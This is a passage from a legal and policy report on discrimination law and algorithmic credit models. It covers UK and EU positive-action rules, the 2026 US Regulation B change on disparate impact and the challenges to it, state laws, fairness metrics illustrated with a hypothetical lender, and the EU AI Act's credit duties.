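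British law has a broader exception. Under section 158 of the Equality Act, an organisation that reasonably thinks a group suffers a disadvantage connected to a protected characteristic may take proportionate steps to help the group overcome it. In *R (Z) v Hackney* (2020), a housing charity let its homes only to Orthodox Jews. The Supreme Court held that this was lawful, given the community's particular needs and the discrimination it faced in the private market. The charity owned about 1% of the borough's social housing, so its policy had little effect on everyone else.

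A loan fund for women starting businesses might meet this test. A lower cut-off for women across a bank's whole business would be much harder to defend, because many men would lose out on loans and milder measures exist, such as accepting other evidence of income. A correction seems easier to call proportionate if it is no larger than a proven error in the model, like the one the American audit found for women. No reported case appears to have decided the point.

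Section 159 sets a narrower rule for hiring and promotion. It lets an employer prefer someone from a disadvantaged group only over a candidate who is no better qualified. In *Furlong v Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019), a force treated all 127 candidates who had passed its interview as equally qualified, then gave priority to those from under-represented groups. An employment tribunal held this unlawful because passing the interview did not make the candidates equally qualified. An employer that used a model's cut-off in the same way would face the same objection.

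The EU directives on race and on sex equality in services let member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages. They do not give private lenders a general permission to do so, so a lender would need permission under national law. The Court of Justice has also been wary of automatic preferences in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a Bremen law that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia because an employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. A formula that adds fixed points for being a woman cannot take such reasons into account, so it looks more like the Bremen law.

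## Whether United States credit law reaches unintended effects

If the invented lender refuses a woman a personal loan, she can bring a disparate impact claim under federal law only if ECOA allows one. The statute doesn't mention disparate impact. Section 701(a) makes it unlawful for a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of sex, race, age or another listed characteristic. For nearly fifty years federal regulators read those words to cover unintended effects. Since July 2026 Regulation B has provided that they don't, and the Supreme Court has never decided which reading is correct.

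### How the regulators changed their position

Congress added race and several other characteristics to ECOA in 1976. The Senate committee wrote in its report on the bill that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and named *Griggs* as a guide. The next year the Federal Reserve Board added a footnote to Regulation B explaining that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other federal agencies endorsed that reading.

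The reversal began in April 2025, when President Trump's Executive Order 14281 set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). An executive order cannot amend a statute or stop private lawsuits, but it can change how federal agencies use their powers.

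The CFPB proposed to amend Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. On 22 April 2026 it adopted the amendment as proposed, effective 21 July. The Justice Department reached the same conclusion in June, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). That opinion was written for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces ECOA against many lenders other than banks.

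In 2018 the same office had told the CFPB that it was reasonable to read ECOA as covering disparate impact. It now says it was answering a different question. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so more than one reading could be acceptable. Since *Loper Bright* ended that deference in 2024, the Office has looked for the single best reading.

### The argument from the text

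The Office of Legal Counsel and the CFPB make much the same argument against effects liability, in four steps:

1. A discrimination statute covers unintended effects only if its text refers to the consequences of an action, and not just to the actor's state of mind.
2. ECOA's text contains no such reference.
3. Nothing in the structure of the statute makes up for that.
4. Legislative history and general purpose cannot override the text.

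The first step comes from *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts must recognise disparate impact claims when a statute's text refers to consequences and that reading fits the statute's purpose. Taken literally, these conditions are sufficient for recognising such claims, but not necessary. The Office of Legal Counsel treats the reference to consequences as necessary because, in its view, the Court has always insisted on language about results, and the Court's record mostly supports that view.

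| Provision | Words about effects | Does it cover disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, section 703(a)(2) | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes (*Griggs*, 1971) |
| Age discrimination at work, section 4(a)(2) | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes (*Smith v. City of Jackson*, 2005) |
| Age discrimination at work, section 4(a)(1) | None | No, in the view of most justices in *Smith* |
| Title VI, on federally funded programs | None | No (*Alexander v. Sandoval*, 2001) |
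| Fair Housing Act, section 804(a), on sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable" | Yes (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015) |
| Fair Housing Act, section 805(a), on home loans and similar transactions | None | Yes (*Inclusive Communities*, 2015) |
| ECOA, section 701(a) | None, according to the CFPB | Undecided |

Supporters of effects liability dispute the second step. *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), a submission from consumer advocates, argues that the phrase "on the basis of" signals disparate impact. Three years before Congress wrote ECOA, the Court in *Griggs* used the same phrase in describing the barriers to employment that Title VII removes. The CFPB replies that *Griggs* used the phrase interchangeably with "because of", and that neither describes an effect.

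The CFPB seems right about that. But the Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that such phrases normally require the characteristic to have been a conscious factor in the lender's decision. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act both use "because of", and the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that those words do not rule out disparate impact, so such phrases are weak evidence for either side.

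### The Fair Housing Act's section on loans

Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act is a more serious problem for the CFPB. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against any person" in home loans because of race, sex and other characteristics. It has no phrase like "otherwise make unavailable", and its wording is very close to ECOA's. The Court nevertheless held that section 805(a) covers disparate impact. A borrower could reasonably argue that if this wording covers unintended effects in mortgages, ECOA's nearly identical wording also covers them in car loans.

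The first of the CFPB's two answers is that section 805(a) takes its meaning from section 804(a), which does refer to effects. For the wording of section 805(a), the Court relied only on *Board of Education v. Harris* (1979), which concerned a law that withheld federal money from certain school districts. One clause of that law covered practices that resulted in the disproportionate dismissal of minority staff, and the next covered districts that "otherwise engaged in discrimination". The Court applied an effects test to both because the clauses were so closely connected. ECOA has no neighbouring clause that could supply an effects test.

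The second answer is that the two statutes' exemptions differ. Section 805 lets property appraisers consider factors other than race, sex and other protected characteristics. An appraiser who considers the quality of local schools is not acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless if the statute covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions instead allow open uses of a protected characteristic that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status or using age in a sound scoring system.

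This is a reasonable way to distinguish the two statutes, but Congress added the appraisers' exemption in 1988, twenty years after it passed the Fair Housing Act. The exemption is therefore evidence of how a later Congress understood an earlier law, and the CFPB and the Office of Legal Counsel give little weight to such evidence when it favours effects liability under ECOA.

Consumer groups also point out that ECOA requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are not. The CFPB answers that intention comes in degrees, from recklessness to purpose. A simpler answer is that a lender can also violate ECOA by accidentally sending a refusal notice late. The provision would have a use even if all discrimination under the Act had to be deliberate, so it proves little about whether the Act covers unintended effects.

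### What Congress meant in the 1970s

The legislative history favours effects liability. Like the Senate report, a House report on the 1976 changes refers courts to *Griggs*. Some House members objected to limiting punitive damages to intentional violations because that would exclude disparate impact cases, which suggests they thought the statute covered such cases.

The Office of Legal Counsel dismisses the reports as later commentary on an older law. In its view, Congress banned credit discrimination in 1974 and only lengthened the list of protected characteristics in 1976. But by the CFPB's own account, Congress "reenacted ECOA in its entirety" in 1976, which weakens the objection. ECOA did not mention race before then, so for a black applicant the reports explain the law that first protected her. The objection has more force for sex and marital status, which the statute covered from the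 start.

Both sides also cite definitions that Congress dropped from draft legislation in 1974. One draft defined discrimination as making an "invidious distinction". A subcommittee removed that definition after a witness warned that "invidious" might imply intent, and consumer groups cite the removal in support of their view. A Senate bill had a looser definition, which covered any arbitrary action based on a characteristic "attributable to" sex or marital status. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the removal of that definition in support of its own view. Neither deletion is good evidence, because a committee can drop a definition for many reasons, including that it thinks "discrimination" is clear enough without one.

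Later events don't settle the question either. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) notes that bills to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997, but most bills fail. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court relied on the fact that Congress amended the Fair Housing Act in 1988 without changing its main prohibitions, after all nine appeals courts to consider the question had accepted disparate impact. The appeals courts had reached no such agreement about ECOA when Congress amended it in 2010.

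### What the courts have decided

The two federal offices count the appeals court decisions differently. The CFPB lists two courts that have found, with little analysis, disparate impact liability under ECOA, and two that have assumed it for the sake of argument. The Office of Legal Counsel says that no appeals court has squarely held that ECOA allows disparate impact claims.

The difference depends partly on *Miller v. American Express* (1982). American Express cancelled Virginia Miller's supplementary card when her husband, the main cardholder, died. The Ninth Circuit held that she did not have to prove intent, because the company had violated a specific rule in Regulation B against ending an account over a change in marital status. She did not need statistics either. The case shows that ECOA liability does not always require proof of intent, but it did not involve a neutral rule with unequal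 effects. Some district courts in the Ninth Circuit have still treated it as binding precedent on disparate impact.

The D.C. Circuit assumed in *Garcia v. Johanns* (2006) that disparate impact claims might be possible, but said that ECOA has none of Title VII's language about effects. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, no court has yet tested ECOA against the framework in *Inclusive Communities*.

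The CFPB has the better textual argument under the Supreme Court's present methods, though not by as much as the Office of Legal Counsel suggests. The Court has accepted effects liability under section 805(a), whose wording is very similar to ECOA's. But three of the five justices in the *Inclusive Communities* majority (Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer) have since left. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well reject disparate impact under ECOA. Such a ruling seems more likely than not.

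### What the amended regulation leaves in place

The old commentary on Regulation B warned lenders that a neutral practice with unequal effects might be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet equally well. The new commentary allows neutral practices unless a lender uses neutral criteria as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disfavouring people because of a protected characteristic.

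A lender that chooses postcodes in order to avoid black borrowers is therefore still violating ECOA. A lender is not violating it if an automated procedure picks hair length from thousands of inputs and nobody notices. The law is less clear when a lender learns what the model is doing and keeps using it. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) was a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, almost all of whom were men. The Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of a harmful effect, not merely in spite of it. If courts apply that standard to ECOA, knowledge alone will not make the lender liable.

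The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a statistical disparity can still suggest intentional discrimination, although the disparity itself is not the violation. Some lenders asked the CFPB to declare that statistics alone can never prove disparate treatment, but it declined and left the question to the courts. Commenters had also warned that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that effects liability may burden developers and discourage models that could expand access to credit. It added that if the statute does not cover neutral models, that was Congress's choice.

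The amendment also narrows a related ban on discouraging people from applying, which used to cover a lender's acts and practices but now covers only words and images. Encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging others. If software shows a lender's advertisements mostly to men, the women who never see them will struggle to use the ban. They could still try to prove intentional discrimination if they later applied and the lender refused them.

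Other federal protections remain, but they leave large gaps. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in loans to buy, improve or repair a home, and in other loans secured by a home. HUD's proposal to repeal its regulation would not change that, because the Supreme Court based its decision on the statute. But the Act doesn't protect several characteristics that ECOA does, such as age, and it doesn't apply to ordinary credit cards, car loans or most business loans. Section 1981, an older civil rights statute, prohibits racial discrimination in all contracts, but NCLC notes that it requires proof of intent.

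Even mortgage claims may become harder to win. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in its opinion on Title VII that an employer only has to show that its practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose". If courts adopted that standard for housing, nearly any model with some ability to predict default would pass, and a borrower's case would depend on finding a less discriminatory alternative.

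### Private suits after July 2026

ECOA lets applicants sue, and the CFPB cannot take that right away. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide for lenders, points out that borrowers can still argue that the statute covers disparate impact. After *Loper Bright*, courts do not have to defer to the CFPB's view or to the Federal Reserve's view from 1977, although they may give some weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after the statute was enacted and held consistently.

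However, ECOA also protects a lender from liability for anything it does in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that stops testing its model in 2026 could rely on this defence if a borrower sues in 2028. The borrower might answer that the amended regulation doesn't tell anyone to use a particular model, so the lender was not conforming to it. It is hard to predict who would win, but the defence could make lawyers reluctant to take such cases, at least those about lending decisions made while the amendment was in force.

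For most lenders, the change in federal supervision probably matters more than the lawsuits. Black and colleagues found that examinations were the main reason lenders did compliance work, and federal examiners no longer have a regulation that calls for lenders to consider unintended effects.

### Two challenges to the rule

On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, D.C. The companies help lenders test their models for discrimination. They say they have already lost work because of the rule, which should help them show that they have a right to sue.

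The plaintiffs argue that the amendment contradicts ECOA and that the CFPB adopted it improperly. The CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments, a period that included Thanksgiving, and did not convene the small business panel that they say the law required. They also call the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis speculative and argue that Russell Vought had no lawful authority to act as the agency's director.

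The CFPB says disparate impact rules push lenders to balance outcomes by race and deter new products. The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that the agency found no example of racial balancing in fifty years. The absence of examples weakens the CFPB's case, since the agency has examined lenders for years and would probably know of some if they existed. The Alliance also cites comments from a group of financial technology companies, including Upstart, that called disparate impact a "pro-innovation framework".

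But the plaintiffs also overstate their case when they say that removing unjustified barriers helps all borrowers "without disadvantaging anyone". This can be true of a simple rule, such as their example of policies on untaxed income, which includes some disability benefits. A lender that compares incomes before tax undervalues these benefits, because the recipient keeps all of the money, and it can correct this without denying anyone else a loan. But replacing a whole model can disadvantage some borrowers. When the invented lender switched to its second model, 40 more women and 40 fewer men got loans.

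Judge Beryl Howell has the case. The plaintiffs did not ask her to suspend the rule during the case, so the rule remains in force. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that both sides agreed to seek judgment without a trial. The schedule required the plaintiffs' first brief by 29 September and the government's by 10 November. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, so a ruling this year is very unlikely.

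The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second challenge in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer reports that they object to the same three changes, which cover disparate impact, discouragement and special purpose credit programs. The case is at an early stage. An appeal would go to a different court from an appeal in the Washington case, and the two courts could issue conflicting rulings, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

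The plaintiffs could win either case without a ruling on what ECOA means. If a judge sets the rule aside because the comment period was too short, the old wording would normally return, but the CFPB could start a new rulemaking. The old wording would not bind courts either. Only a ruling on the statute itself would settle whether lenders face effects liability for personal loans.

### State law

Many lenders will face liability for discriminatory effects under state law whatever happens to ECOA. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination, though not all of them cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders in writing, on the day the CFPB published its rule, that a credit decision with a disparate impact may violate state law. In May, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing statute.

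In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a regulation on disparate impact to implement its Law Against Discrimination, which covers credit, jobs and housing. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group for home lenders, has sued to overturn the regulation.

ECOA is a poor basis for challenging a state rule of this kind. It overrides state law on credit discrimination only where the two are inconsistent, and the CFPB cannot find a state law inconsistent if that law gives applicants greater protection. A challenger would do better to argue that the state agency exceeded its powers under state law, or that effects liability puts unconstitutional pressure on lenders to consider race. The constitutional argument would also threaten effects liability in every other state and under the Fair Housing Act.

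In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general issued joint guidance on discrimination law that covers lending, among other areas. They recommend collecting data to check whether policies are fair. They acknowledge that the guidance creates no new obligations, but lenders can learn from it who may investigate them. A national lender can't easily run one model for New York and another for Texas, so it may keep testing everywhere. A lender that operates only in states without such laws has much less reason to test.

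### Using bans on unfair practices instead

Massachusetts used its consumer protection statute to enforce ECOA against Earnest, the student lender. If ECOA does not cover unintended effects, the state could not bring disparate-impact claims this way. It would have to rely on its own discrimination law or argue that the model was unfair in its own right.

Gillis and colleagues examine the second option in detail. Federal law and every state's law prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

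- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it

The FTC first used this test against discrimination in 2022, in a case against Passport, a group of car dealers. One commissioner objected that the FTC Act is not a discrimination statute. The CFPB tried to add discrimination to its manual on unfair practices the same year, but a federal court in Texas struck down the change in 2023, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. The approach therefore has better prospects under state laws on unfair practices, which allow attorneys general and usually consumers to sue, although seven states exempt most lenders.

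Gillis and colleagues argue that unfairness is a separate test from disparate impact and can lead to different results, although many regulators and scholars have treated the two as the same. The unfairness test weighs harm against benefit, and it has no separate step at which a plaintiff proposes a less discriminatory alternative.

The maternity example, in which a lender counts late payment as default, shows where the unfairness test could work well. Of the people the lender refuses, 11% of the men and 7% of the women would never catch up. If equal numbers of men and women apply, 9% of loans to the refused applicants would go bad. The lender would earn an average of 100 per loan (0.91 × 1,000 − 0.09 × 9,000), so its refusals harm applicants and lose it money. A regulator could call this unfair without comparing men and women. The applicants could not reasonably avoid the injury if they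 could not know how the lender defined default, or if other lenders defined it the same way.

The test works much less well for the choice between the invented lender's first two models. Each refuses 950 people and earns the same profit, and they differ only in how many men and women they approve. If a court only adds up the injuries to consumers, the totals are equal. The court would have to treat the approval gap between men and women as an injury in itself to prefer the second model, and that idea comes from discrimination law.

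Gillis and colleagues also find that regulators have not settled whether losing a loan is always a substantial injury, whether an applicant can reasonably avoid that injury by going to another lender, or how to weigh a lender's gain in accuracy against the harm to the people it refuses. A developer would have to choose answers to all three questions before testing a model for unfairness.

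## Turning the legal tests into requirements for a model

A developer choosing between two models needs something to measure. Discrimination statutes contain phrases such as "particular disadvantage" and "business necessity", but no figure for how large a gap a credit model may produce. The few official numbers, such as the four-fifths rule and the 5% trigger for pay audits, mainly indicate when to look more closely. Computer scientists have proposed dozens of fairness metrics (formulas for comparing how a model treats different groups), and three of them roughly correspond to questions that courts ask.

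### Demographic parity, conditional parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity, as Sargeant and Magnusson define it, requires the average predicted risk in each group, such as women, to equal the average among everyone. Equal averages do not guarantee equal decisions when the lender uses a cut-off, although Sargeant and Magnusson say they lead to equal decisions if the lender applies the same decision rule to all applicants. Suppose half the men have a predicted risk of 3% and half have 13%, while every woman has 8%. Both groups average 8%, but a lender with a cut-off of 10% approves half the men and all the women. A lender should therefore compare approval rates as well.

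Demographic parity resembles the first question in a claim of indirect discrimination or disparate impact, which is whether a rule puts a group at a disadvantage. The invented lender fails demographic parity because it approves 60% of men and 45% of women. It could equalise these rates by setting separate cut-offs for men and women, but that would be direct discrimination.

Conditional parity requires equal treatment only among people who match on certain legitimate inputs. The hypothetical lender passes if income is the input, since it approves men and women at the same rate within each income band. The metric resembles a direct discrimination claim, which compares the claimant with a similar person. New York's investigators made much the same comparison when they examined the Apple Card.

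Equalised odds requires the model to approve the same share of men as of women among applicants who would repay, and the same share of men as of women among those who would default. The law has no exact equivalent, but the metric is relevant when a lender cites accuracy to justify its model, because a court may want to know whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group.

To apply it to the invented lender, suppose that 90% of high-income applicants and 80% of low-income applicants would repay, whatever their sex. Suppose also that the model approves 80% of the high-income applicants who would repay and 30% of the low-income applicants who would.

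| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 870 | 840 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 576 (66%) | 432 (51%) |
| Would default | 130 | 160 |
| Approved, of those who would default | 24 (18%) | 18 (11%) |

The model fails equalised odds, because a woman who would repay is much less likely to get a loan than a man who would repay. But 4% of approved men and 4% of approved women default, so the lender's loan book shows no difference in their default rates.

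Unless the lender approves nobody who would default, it cannot satisfy equalised odds and also have equal default rates among the men and women it approves. Within each group, the odds that an approved applicant repays equal the odds for the whole group, multiplied by the approval rate of good borrowers divided by that of bad ones. Equalised odds makes both approval rates, and therefore the multiplier, the same for men and women. Since 87% of the men and 84% of the women would repay, the approved women would default more often. A developer therefore has to choose between the metrics, and the statutes don't specify which to prefer.

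### The case against automating the legal test

Wachter and colleagues argue that developers cannot get the missing formula from European discrimination law, because EU courts decide case by case and their choices are partly moral and political. A developer who fixes those choices in code is making decisions that belong to a judge, and may work for the company whose conduct is in question.

They also warn that without a standard, companies can pick the metrics that suit them best. The invented lender, for example, would report conditional parity and leave out the other two.

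They propose a standard statistic that every court would see but that would not decide the case. They want consistent procedures for assessing evidence but would leave its interpretation to judges. This seems sensible, although it limits their claim that automating fairness may be impossible in Europe, because a computer can calculate the statistic each month and alert someone when it rises.

### Conditional demographic disparity

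The statistic compares a group's share of the people who receive unfavourable decisions with its share of those who receive favourable ones. Wachter and colleagues chose it because it matches what they call the Court of Justice's "gold standard" for a prima facie case. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men and women who can and cannot meet a requirement.

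At the invented lender, women are 550 of the 950 people refused and 450 of the 1,050 people approved. The demographic disparity is the difference between women's share of the refusals and their share of the approvals. The conditional version repeats the calculation among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as income.

| Applicants | Women's share of those refused | Women's share of those approved | Disparity |
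|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.9% | 42.9% | 15.0 points |
| High income | 36.4% | 36.4% | 0 |
| Low income | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 |

The disparity disappears once the calculation takes income into account.

The advantage of the unconditional disparity over the adverse impact ratio is that a lender can't make it look much better just by approving more people. When the lender moved its cut-off from strict to lenient, the ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.89, while the disparity fell only from 14.3 points to 12.5. With the original cut-off, the disparity was 15.0 points.

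But the measure depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose that only 100 women apply, along with 1,000 men, and that the approval rates are still 45% and 60%. Women then make up 12.1% of those refused and 7.0% of those approved. The disparity is 5.1 points, two-thirds lower than before, even though the lender treats each woman the same way. A court that compared figures across groups could easily underestimate the harm to a small minority.

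A single average can also hide opposite effects, so a court would learn more from the separate figures for each band. Amazon's SageMaker software, which offers the measure to developers, averages the disparities across bands, weighted by the number of applicants in each. If women had a disparity of 10 points in one band and minus 10 in another band of the same size, the average would be zero.

### Who decides that income counts?

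The hypothetical lender has a disparity of 15 points or of zero, depending on whether income is a legitimate condition, which cannot be determined from the statistic itself. If the lender calculates the disparity during development, its staff will choose the conditions, and they have an obvious reason to include income. They will also choose the width of the income bands, and using ten bands instead of two may reveal a gap.

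Regulators have decided how lenders may use a few inputs. Regulation B, for example, does not let lenders discount income because it comes from part-time work. For most other inputs, a court has to decide.

Under Sargeant and Magnusson's causal test, an input is legitimate if it would belong in a perfect model of how the outcome comes about. A postcode belongs in a model for flood insurance because it carries information about the land and past floods, but it should not be in a model of a university applicant's merit. Income passes the test for credit because people with more money can repay more easily.

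The causal test helps to exclude inputs like hair length, but it is not sufficient. Maternity leave may cause some women to pay late, yet a lender that refused women because they were pregnant would still discriminate directly. The test also doesn't show how much weight an input deserves, which is what the women at the invented lender are disputing.

The timing of the decision matters as much as who makes it. Wachter and colleagues want courts to use their statistic when assessing whether the claimant has a prima facie case. If the statistic already accounts for income at that stage, the claimant loses before the lender has defended its use of income. It would be fairer to start with the unconditional figure and let the lender add only conditions it can justify.

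### Equal errors instead of equal outcomes

Sargeant and Magnusson think that most metrics measure the wrong thing. If women really are more likely to default in some situation, a model that predicts this has made no mistake. They would look instead at the model's error, the difference between the risk it predicts and the true risk:

ε = p̂(y | x) − p(y | x_true)

Here y is the outcome, such as default, and x is what the lender knows about the applicant. The first term is the model's estimate. The second is the true probability given x_true, the features that really determine her risk, some of which the lender may not have recorded. Their metric, conditional estimation parity, requires

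E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l]

where E means the average, x_p is the protected characteristic and x_l stands for the legitimate inputs. In words, among people with the same legitimate inputs, the model's average error should be the same for every group. If it overestimates the risk of low-income women by three points, it should overestimate the risk of low-income men by three points too.

The metric separates two kinds of uncertainty. Even a perfect model could not foresee every default, because some borrowers will lose their jobs unexpectedly. Sargeant and Magnusson treat this uncertainty as a general risk for which the lender is not to blame. They consider the lender legally responsible for the uncertainty that comes from its data and modelling. They don't expect courts to impose liability for every harmful error, and think a court would consider what the lender did to find and reduce the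 disparity. This forecast is plausible, but British courts have yet to confirm it.

The metric is equivalent to conditional parity if men and women with the same legitimate inputs have the same true average risk. The two differ when those risks differ, as in the earlier example of men and women with the same income and payment history.

| | True risk | Prediction without sex | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
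| Men | 11% | 10% | −1 point |
| Women | 9% | 10% | +1 point |

The model without sex satisfies conditional parity because it gives everyone the same prediction. It fails conditional estimation parity because that prediction is too favourable for the men and too unfavourable for the women. Adding sex to the model would remove both errors, but the lender would then directly discriminate against the men under section 13 of the Equality Act. A developer who made conditional estimation parity a requirement could therefore break the law.

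The lawful alternative is to look for better information about individuals. If the men in the example default more often because they change jobs more often, the lender could ask about job changes. Sometimes no such information will exist, and the lender will have to accept the errors.

The metric is also of little use in the dispute at the invented lender. If the model is equally accurate for men and women in each income band, the lender passes, even though it approves 150 fewer women than men and a second model could have approved 40 more women for the same profit. The claimant's best argument is that the lender didn't need to weigh income so heavily, but that argument concerns justification, which is a separate question.

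### The true risk is never observed

A borrower with a true default risk of 10% either repays or defaults, and the lender can't learn the true risk from either outcome. Sargeant and Magnusson acknowledge that this makes errors hard to evaluate. They suggest that courts "can operate as an oracle", because judges also reason about how a decision ought to have been made. A court can decide whether a lender should have considered job changes, but a judge knows no more about an applicant's true risk than the lender does.

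The difficulty is smaller for groups than for individuals because, over many loans, the share of borrowers who default approaches their average true risk. The lender can estimate its average error for low-income women by subtracting their actual default rate from their average predicted risk. The audit of American personal loans checked calibration by race and sex in a similar way.

This check has three limits. The first is that it needs many loans to detect a small error. The invented lender approved only 150 low-income women and 75 low-income men. If the model predicts a 4% risk of default for all of them, the lender expects about six women and three men to default. By chance alone, the difference between the two default rates would typically vary by about 2.8 percentage points, so the lender would probably not notice if the model overestimated the women's risk by two points more than the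 men's. With a hundred times as many loans, the typical variation would shrink to about 0.3 points.

The lender also doesn't learn whether the 450 low-income women it refused, the people most likely to complain, would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them. Under the assumptions used for equalised odds, about a quarter would default, so the lender would lose about 1,500 on the average test loan, or about 150,000 on 100 loans. A large bank might pay that for better information, but a small lender probably would not.

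The third limit is that the records may measure the wrong outcome. In the maternity example, the check would find no error because the model correctly forecast late payment for both sexes.

Conditional estimation parity is most useful as an internal test for lenders with many loans and reliable records. A claimant would struggle to prove a violation because she would need the lender's predictions and years of repayment data.

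### Duties that apply before anyone complains

Legislators can avoid choosing a metric by requiring organisations to examine their systems in advance. Three laws do this. They all require a process rather than a particular approval rate, but they differ in how much they borrow from discrimination law.

| Law | Whom it binds | What they must do | Use of discrimination law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector equality duty (Great Britain) | Public authorities and others carrying out public functions | Consider how to eliminate discrimination and advance equality | Adopts the Equality Act's own definitions |
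| EU AI Act (credit duties from 2 December 2027) | Companies that supply or use AI systems to assess consumers' creditworthiness | Manage risks, examine data for bias, keep records, provide human oversight | Refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Companies that supply or use automated systems for important decisions, including lending | Give notices, keep records, correct data, offer human review | New duties are procedural; liability for discrimination stays with existing law |

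### Bridges and the police cameras

South Wales Police used cameras to scan faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the practice after encountering the cameras in December 2017 and March 2018. One of his arguments relied on section 149 of the Equality Act, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination.

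In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty because it had never tried to verify, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court reached this conclusion without proof that the software was biased. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data for commercial reasons, which the court found understandable, but this did not relieve the police of their own duty. An officer checked each match before anyone acted on it, but the court held that this was not enough to meet the duty either.

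Such a rule would let the refused woman challenge a lender for not testing its model, even if she had not first obtained approval rates by sex. But section 149 does not bind private lenders. A bank can buy a score, accept the supplier's refusal to explain it and never test it by sex, without breaching any equality duty until someone shows a disadvantage. Even a public authority only has to consider the evidence properly. It may then keep the system, though it remains liable if the system turns out to discriminate.

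### The AI Act's duties for credit models

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so most of the Act's duties apply to them. These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). As enacted in 2024, the Act exempted systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

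The AI Act's creditworthiness category does not cover fraud detection systems or assessments of companies. The European Commission's draft guidelines define an assessment of creditworthiness as one of a person's "ability and willingness" to meet payment obligations, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires that the system "infers" how to produce its outputs. A scorecard whose points a credit manager chose by hand may therefore not qualify, even if it disadvantages women more than a machine learning model would.

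The heaviest duties apply to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own model is a provider, but one that buys a score is usually only a deployer, with lighter duties such as human oversight and monitoring. The 2024 text also requires banks to assess a credit model's effect on fundamental rights before first using the model.

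Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to discrimination law. It requires providers to examine data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law" (quoted in Davenport, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. A separate provision on sensitive data lets them process data on ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions.

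The reference to EU law brings in the legal concepts along with their uncertainty. The invented lender's records correctly show that its female applicants earn less. Whether that is likely to lead to prohibited discrimination depends on whether the lender can justify the weight its model gives to income. No court will have ruled on that when the developer examines the data, so the developer has to predict the ruling. Wachter and colleagues describe this difficulty.

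Technical standards could make the task more definite. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard, on quality management, and according to the European Parliament the rest were still in development. If a later standard specifies a metric for bias, that metric may become the usual test for credit models in Europe. An applicant could still sue under the equality directives even if the model met it.

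### What remains of Colorado's AI law

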